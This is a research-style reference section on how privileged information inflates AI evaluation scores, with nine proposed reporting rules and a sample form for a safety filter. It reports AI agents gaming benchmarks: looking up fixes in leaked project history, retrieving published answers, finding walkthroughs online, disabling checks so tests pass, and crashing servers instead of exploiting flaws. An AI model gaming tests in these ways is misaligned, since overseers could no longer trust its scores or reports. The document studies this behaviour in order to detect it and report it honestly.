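Removing the input is appropriate when the information won't be available in actual use. The coding benchmark in the table had deleted later history from Python projects but not from the others, so agents could use a pull-request number in the task description to look up the fix. After the cleanup, none of the eight models in *Claw-SWE-Bench* improved. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, or 24 tasks. Qwen 3.6-flash lost six tasks, a drop that could be ordinary variation between runs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a fair way to run this comparison on a related benchmark, by keeping the visible files identical and deleting only the later history.

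Removal is often incomplete. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Another page, a timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025, revealed the answer to a question about whether the two countries would go to war, because it didn't mention a war. A filter that looks for a statement of the answer could miss that.

Testing a model without the privileged information can also miss a dependence that matters when the information is present but its link to the answer has changed. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained three open models on multiple-choice questions where the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. Without the note, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy. When Jia and Wu moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12%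 to 16% for models trained without notes. A nonsense word worked as well as "Reward", and an instruction to ignore the note barely helped the two models that received it.

The 72% to 78% figure is a fair forecast if users' questions will never carry such notes, but it is badly mistaken if another program will attach quality scores that are sometimes wrong. Only moving the note reveals that error. The notes were artificial, and Jia and Wu don't claim that anything moves them in deployment. On maths questions, removing the note did expose a problem, because accuracy without it was only 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with an unreliable note.

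Testers can't simply delete a trace that runs through a whole image. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) instead trained a model to ignore whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, which improved its results at outside hospitals. This approach requires someone to identify the trace first, and *Invisible Shortcuts* found that reducing sensitivity to one trace can change sensitivity to others.

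**Substituting a recovered version** suits information that will be noisier in use. It measures how much realistic errors reduce performance, but it shows no gap if the model never learned to use the information, which may have happened with Assembly101. The substitute can itself be privileged, a risk Ramadan and colleagues warn about with present-on-admission flags.

**Testing at an outside site or in a later period** can catch a cue whose link to the diagnosis has changed. It misses cues whose link is the same everywhere, such as chest drains, and a small outside sample can miss a real drop. Zech and colleagues' network, trained on NIH images, scored 0.750 on NIH images and 0.725 on images from Indiana. The difference was not significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence interval for its score ran from 0.644 to 0.807. The score can also change for unrelated reasons,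 and may rise if the outside hospital's labels are cleaner.

Using more recent questions also helps in backtests, because websites have had less time to update their pages. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 and on 27% for those from 2025.

An end-to-end test catches steps that the testers did for the system, including ones nobody thought to list, but it doesn't catch tuned thresholds or corrected alarms. It can also pass a system that got the right answer in the wrong way, like the Qwen model that gave correct values without opening a datasheet. Ye and Lin now log every tool call and flag correct answers from agents that never opened the datasheet or never used the search or table tools. These rules raised no false alarms on 207 clean runs and caught all 50 planted faults, but the faults consisted of withholding the tools whose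 use the rules check. An agent that opened and searched the datasheet but then copied the value from its prompt would still pass.

Researchers can also use logs to help determine whether an agent used what it found. On MedQA, Wang and colleagues compared an agent's answer just before and after each of 39 steps in which it retrieved the published answer. The agent was right three times before and 35 times after. The increase is somewhat exaggerated because they counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer.

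### Why the gaps cannot be ranked

Sorting the first table by the size of the drop would be misleading because the figures use different metrics and even one case can have several gaps. Without the task label, elastic weight consolidation loses 35 points if guessing scores 50% in both tests, and 79 points if the harder test has ten possible answers. The gap for cooking videos is 14.6, 32.0 or 38.5 points, depending on which models the developer retrains. GPT-3.5's 47.9-point gap on CommonSenseQA shrinks to 13.9 points if the developer keeps the first answer instead of using a bad recovery procedure.

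Dividing each gap by the total benefit of the information doesn't solve this. On the Breakfast videos, a true history adds 40.6 points to video alone and a recognised history adds 8.6, or 21% of that benefit. On EPIC-100, a recognised history keeps half the benefit, but that is 0.3 of 0.6 points from a single run, so the percentage means very little.

A shared metric would not be enough to compare the cases either. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) made 600 paired comparisons between clean and leaking versions of tests, using the same metric, models and data splits for both versions. The leaks came from bad data preparation, unlike most of those in the table, but the same difficulty arises. For one leak, Sharma added a meaningless category to each record and replaced it with the average outcome for that category, including outcomes from the test set. This raised AUROC by 9.79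 points on one dataset and by almost nothing on another, where the clean score was already 0.997 and had almost no room to rise.

The leak had a larger effect when categories were small, because each record's own outcome makes up about 1/c of the average in a category of c records. With logistic regression, the leak added 5.87 points when categories had about two records and 0.61 when they had 50. The effects also depended on the type of model. Copying test records into the training data added 2.55 points for random forests and only 0.65 for logistic regression, while using test labels to help choose inputs hurt the reliability of logistic regression more than that of random forests.

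The three leaks that consistently raised scores added an average of 2.42 points (95% interval 0.62 to 4.89), 1.93 points (0.63 to 3.39) and 1.52 points (0.40 to 2.80). These intervals overlap heavily, so the order could easily change with different datasets.

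## Rules for reporting safety evaluations

A reader can interpret an evaluation score only if the developer reports what the system received during the test and whether it would also receive it in deployment. Many checklists cover the first point, but few cover the second.

### What existing checklists ask

PROBAST, a tool for reviewing medical prediction models, includes the most direct question, which is whether every input is available when someone would use the model. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates the tool for machine learning. A reviewer who asked that question would catch the infection models that used the total time a catheter had stayed in. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a related checklist for authors, covers how and when researchers measured each input and how users should handle a missing one. None of these tools requires a second score measured without the doubtful input.

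Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet asks scientists to argue in writing that their work is free of each type of leakage, which includes justifying every feature as legitimate for the claim. REFORMS, a checklist written by 19 researchers, includes the same request as one of its 32 items (AI Snake Oil, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*). Both cover the model's inputs and the separation of training from test data, but not retries that depend on the answer key or alarms that a script corrects before counting them.

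Mohammadi and Rowlands offer seven questions, which in plain terms are:

1. Are all the inputs available without annotation?
2. Did they all exist at prediction time?
3. Did the testers take any intermediate fact, such as the list of past actions, from the ground truth?
4. What recovery procedure would supply that fact in real use?
5. How well does the context alone predict the answer?
6. How much does the gap depend on the quality of the recovery, or on annotated boundaries?
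7. Do the researchers report matched scores with and without the privileged information separately?

These seven questions come closest to what a reader needs. But they concern what a model receives, so a team could answer them all and still have tuned its threshold on the test labels. They also don't cover agents that find the answer themselves.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed reporting standard in AI safety. Its 28 criteria apply to reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For full credit, a developer must describe the prompts, tools and sampling method, and say whether it chose its score thresholds before or after the run. None of the criteria covers whether a person misusing the model would have the same help.

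That omission affects the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote as an example of good reporting. Their imaginary developer generates five responses to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. It also allows up to three more responses when the first attempts score badly. If those scores come from the grading rubric, as the wording suggests, the procedure has the same fault as the retry loops of 2023. The sample text discloses the procedure, as STREAM requires, but doesn't label the result as an oracle score. In a sample table, the imaginary model's score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the developer switches to the best of five responses, although the second test also allows more time and longer answers.

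Guidance from 2026 is more general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as is practical. It does not cover tests of safeguards, and it covers agents only to a limited extent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to state which contexts of use their results apply to. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tool access, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. One of the 37 items in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) is to document deployment assumptions.

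A developer could disclose a privileged input under any of these headings, but a careless developer could fill in all of them without noticing that the evaluation used one.

### Nine proposed rules

The rules below are this reference's own proposal. They would work best as additions to a checklist that developers already use. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recommends the same approach for VERSIO-AI, its checklist for tests of off-the-shelf models.

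1. List every input, setting and scoring step, with its source and whether it will exist in use. A list of inputs alone would miss the retry loops, the tuned thresholds, the corrected alarms and the safety fixes. Even the answer format belongs on the list. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a virology benchmark in a format with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. As Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to identify every correct option. The questions also differed slightly between the two versions.

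2. Label an oracle score as one wherever it appears, including in the abstract and the announcement. Most people who repeat a headline figure haven't read the methods section.

3. Print a matched score without the privileged information beside it, from the same test items and a comparable system. If nobody has measured one, write "not measured". A reader who sees only the oracle score can't tell whether the gap is 32 points, as on the Breakfast videos, or close to zero.

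4. Name the recovery procedure behind the matched score, because the size of the gap depends on it.

5. Give a blind baseline, with as many attempts as the real system had. This is often the cheapest check, and it would have exposed both the random anomaly alarms and the hospital diagnosis codes.

6. Fix thresholds, prompts and stopping rules before the final test, using other items. The International Network counts adjusting them on the reported items among the most common and serious mistakes in this work. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. A filter's threshold also needs harmless examples that resemble the operator's real traffic.

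7. Run an end-to-end test. An accurate detector did almost nothing for the conventional model that Mankash and colleagues tested, because its fix didn't work.

8. Check agents' transcripts for answers they found during the test, and describe the check. An agent may find an answer in one run and miss it in the next, so inspecting the benchmark once isn't enough.

9. Word the claim to fit the condition tested. "Refuses 95% of requests that testers had labelled harmful" and "protects against 95% of harmful requests" are different claims, and only the first follows from a test in which labels decided when to apply the fix.

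### How to check transcripts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has applied the eighth rule to its own past tests. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, used AI models to search the records of those tests for agents that had succeeded by cheating. The percentages below are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3 |
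| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench, on exploiting known security flaws | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8 |

Only the first two rows involve privileged information. In the other two, the agents exploited a weak grader without learning the answer. Finding answers therefore made little difference to these totals, and a developer with similar figures could report them in one line. But rates from 2025 may not hold for newer agents, and the figures cover only three benchmarks.

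Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, and spot checks can miss rare events. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends starting with model reviewers that flag too much, then using human judgements to refine their instructions. CAISI combined the verdicts of several models and gave them the intended solution to each task, which helped them recognise unintended solutions. Sharing the intended solution is fair because the reviewing models aren't the ones being tested.

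CAISI also had to decide what an agent may look up. Its old instructions for CVE-Bench banned any search for further details about the flaw. The new ones let the agent download the target program's source code, as a human security researcher often would, but forbid published analyses of the flaw and code that exploits it. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, while in security tests agents can install software and visit approved sites.

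Unless evaluators write such settings down, they don't know how their tests differ. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted.

### SWE-bench's two settings

The original SWE-bench paper, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), is an early example of good reporting. The models of the time couldn't search a large project by themselves, so the researchers had to put some of its code in the prompt, which they did in two ways. In the "oracle" setting, they supplied the files that the project's programmers had changed to fix the bug. In the other setting, a standard search program chose files that shared words with the bug report.

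Claude 2, the best model in the comparison, solved 4.8% of the problems with the correct files and 1.96% with the retrieved ones. The privileged-information gap was only 2.8 points, but the oracle score was more than twice the matched one. Jimenez and colleagues named the recovery procedure and explained that an engineer starting work on a bug may not know which files need changing. The search program often found none of the right files, so a better program would probably have narrowed the gap.

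The paper follows the second, third and fourth rules, although it didn't prevent the later problem with project histories. A report can disclose the help testers gave on purpose and still miss help they left behind by accident. Current agents search the project themselves, so testers no longer need to choose files for them.

### The form for a safety filter

The form below applies the rules to the invented safety filter from earlier, in which a detector selects which requests receive a fix that makes the model refuse.

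| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | A public chatbot refuses harmful requests |
| Input: text of the request | Comes from the user; exists in use |
| Decision: which requests get the fix | Testers' labels in the oracle test, which do not exist in use; the detector in the matched calculation |
| Setting: detector threshold | Flags 5% of harmless requests; source of those requests not recorded |
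| Scoring | Share of harmful requests refused; labels serve only to count them |
| Oracle score | 95% |
| Matched score | 76%, calculated; between 75% and 80%, depending on how failures overlap |
| Recovery procedure | The detector, which catches 80% of harmful requests |
| Privileged-information gap | 19 points |
| Blind baseline | Word list not tried; flagging 5% of requests at random would give about 5% protection |
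| False alarms | 4,995 per 100,000 requests, if 100 of the 100,000 are harmful; 1.6% of alarms are right |
| End-to-end test | Not run |
| Transcript check | Not applicable; the filter has no tools |
| Claim the evidence supports | "We estimate that the filter would stop about 76% of harmful requests like those we tested, while flagging 5% of harmless ones. We have not yet tested the detector and the fix together." |

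Three entries still need work. A simple word list might catch nearly as many requests as the detector, which would suggest that the test requests were too easy. An end-to-end test would replace the calculated 76% with a measured figure and show whether the fix works as well on the requests the detector catches as on the full set.

The most serious omission may be the source of the threshold, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that a threshold set on unrepresentative prompts can flag far more real prompts than intended. If this filter flagged 20% of harmless requests, its oracle score would still be 95%, but it would raise 19,980 false alarms per 100,000 requests, and only 0.4% of its alarms would be right.

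### Cost, secrecy and unknown uses

Some of the rules take only minutes to follow, such as labelling a score or rewording a claim. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. A matched score can be expensive, since someone may have to build a recogniser or recruit people to draw boxes. The International Network considers it an open question which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. One reasonable order is to complete the list of inputs and run a blind baseline for every test, then pay for matched and end-to-end tests when someone will rely on the score for a safety decision. A small team could also leave a score unmatched, as long as it reported that.

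Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some entries than others. Publishing the examples used to test a weapons filter could help an attacker, and a published test set may end up in later models' training data. But stating that testers supplied the category of harm reveals very little. If a detail is dangerous, STREAM lets a developer withhold it from the public, share it with an independent party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. ISED also distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. A developer could therefore withhold the content of an input but still publish its source and whether it is available when the system is in use.

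Developers of general-purpose models don't know all the uses, so they can't know whether an input will exist in each one. This is a reason to attach the form to a claim instead of to the model. A company that advertises a model for both drawing around known tumours and finding new ones needs two forms, since a doctor can supply the box only in the first case. The list of sources still helps with unforeseen uses, because a later buyer who reads that a radiologist drew every box can judge whether their own staff could do the same.

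### When a generous test is the right one

Oracle scores are useful as upper bounds, which developers need when they want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, if a company wants to show that its model can't give expert help with dangerous laboratory work, a failure is stronger evidence when the model had extra information and repeated attempts. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the developer treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, partly because choosing from a list is easier than helping in a real laboratory. The first version of the SWE-bench paper similarly quoted the oracle scores in its abstract to show how little the models could do.

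A filter that receives the label during evaluation looks safer than it is, so its score is misleading evidence that the safeguard works. Giving a model hints has the opposite effect, making it look more dangerous than it is. A report should therefore state which way the extra information is likely to move the score and whether that makes the safety claim easier or harder to support.

Extra information doesn't always raise a score, so a developer who uses an oracle score to rule out a dangerous ability has to show that the information helped, for example by also running the test without it.

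### Whether checklists change what people do

MIMIC's documentation warned that hospitals assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, but 40.2% of the same-stay prediction studies in Ramadan and colleagues' review still used them. A checklist, unlike a warning in a manual, at least makes the author write an answer, but an author who believes a code is legitimate will write that it is.

Few developers volunteer even simple facts about their evaluations. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or a sampling setting. Some of the missing details may exist in documents outside their collection. They also observe that developers have rarely adopted documentation that someone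 has to fill in by hand.

Reed and colleagues graded three unusually detailed model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found seven criteria that none of them met. No report gave an example question or a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. The reports predate STREAM, so these results are a baseline and can't show whether the standard changes anything.

The best evidence for checklists concerns finding errors, not preventing them. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers that used machine learning to predict civil wars and found leakage in all of them. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression, a much older method. On the project's Princeton University page, they write that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, but that a model info sheet would have revealed each one. Because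 they designed the sheet and already knew about the errors, this is weaker evidence than a trial with authors who did neither. They also acknowledge that the sheets can't stop researchers from making false claims.

Two changes would make the proposed form less dependent on goodwill. First, the test software could fill in as much of it as possible. It can record each time a script reads the labels, when someone last changed a threshold, and which websites an agent visited. People would only have to judge whether each item would be available when the system is in use. Second, someone with power over the result could require the form. McCaslin and colleagues consider the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 perhaps the most successful of its kind in machine learning, and conferences can reject papers. Hospitals and government buyers could also refuse to consider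 an oracle score reported without a matched one. Even wide adoption wouldn't prove that the answers on the form were true.

### Who could check the form

An outsider can verify a model info sheet only by reproducing the analysis, and the same is true of most of this form. Outside checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Unrecorded differences in tools or settings could explain some of that disagreement.

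Published transcripts make results on public benchmarks easy to check. The SWE-bench project hosts records of the attempts on its leaderboard, and CAISI notes that these records let other people measure the effect of the leaked project history after it was discovered. Checking private tests of safeguards requires someone inside the company, because the relevant evidence is in test code, labels and logs that the public can't see.

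Some outsiders already test models in cooperation with developers. OpenAI says its testing partnerships with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which covered safeguards against biological misuse, led to improvements in its systems. The evaluator SecureBio has assessed several models before release and published reports independently of the developers.

To check the whole form, an assessor would need to be able to search the scoring script for every use of the labels, compare the date of a threshold with the date of the final run, and repeat a test with one input removed. An assessor who is allowed to query the model but not read the test code could measure a matched score but couldn't confirm that the list of inputs is complete. A developer who is allowed to redact the assessor's report could remove the line that identifies a privileged input. Any agreement on access should therefore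 guarantee that the assessor can publish whether each input is available in actual use, even when its content has to stay secret.

Outside assessors can't cover every developer or every test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. A developer could state on the form which level, if any, its answers have reached. A smaller developer could ask a colleague who didn't build the test to fill in the form separately from the code and compare the two versions, much as Ye and Lin did with their answer strings.
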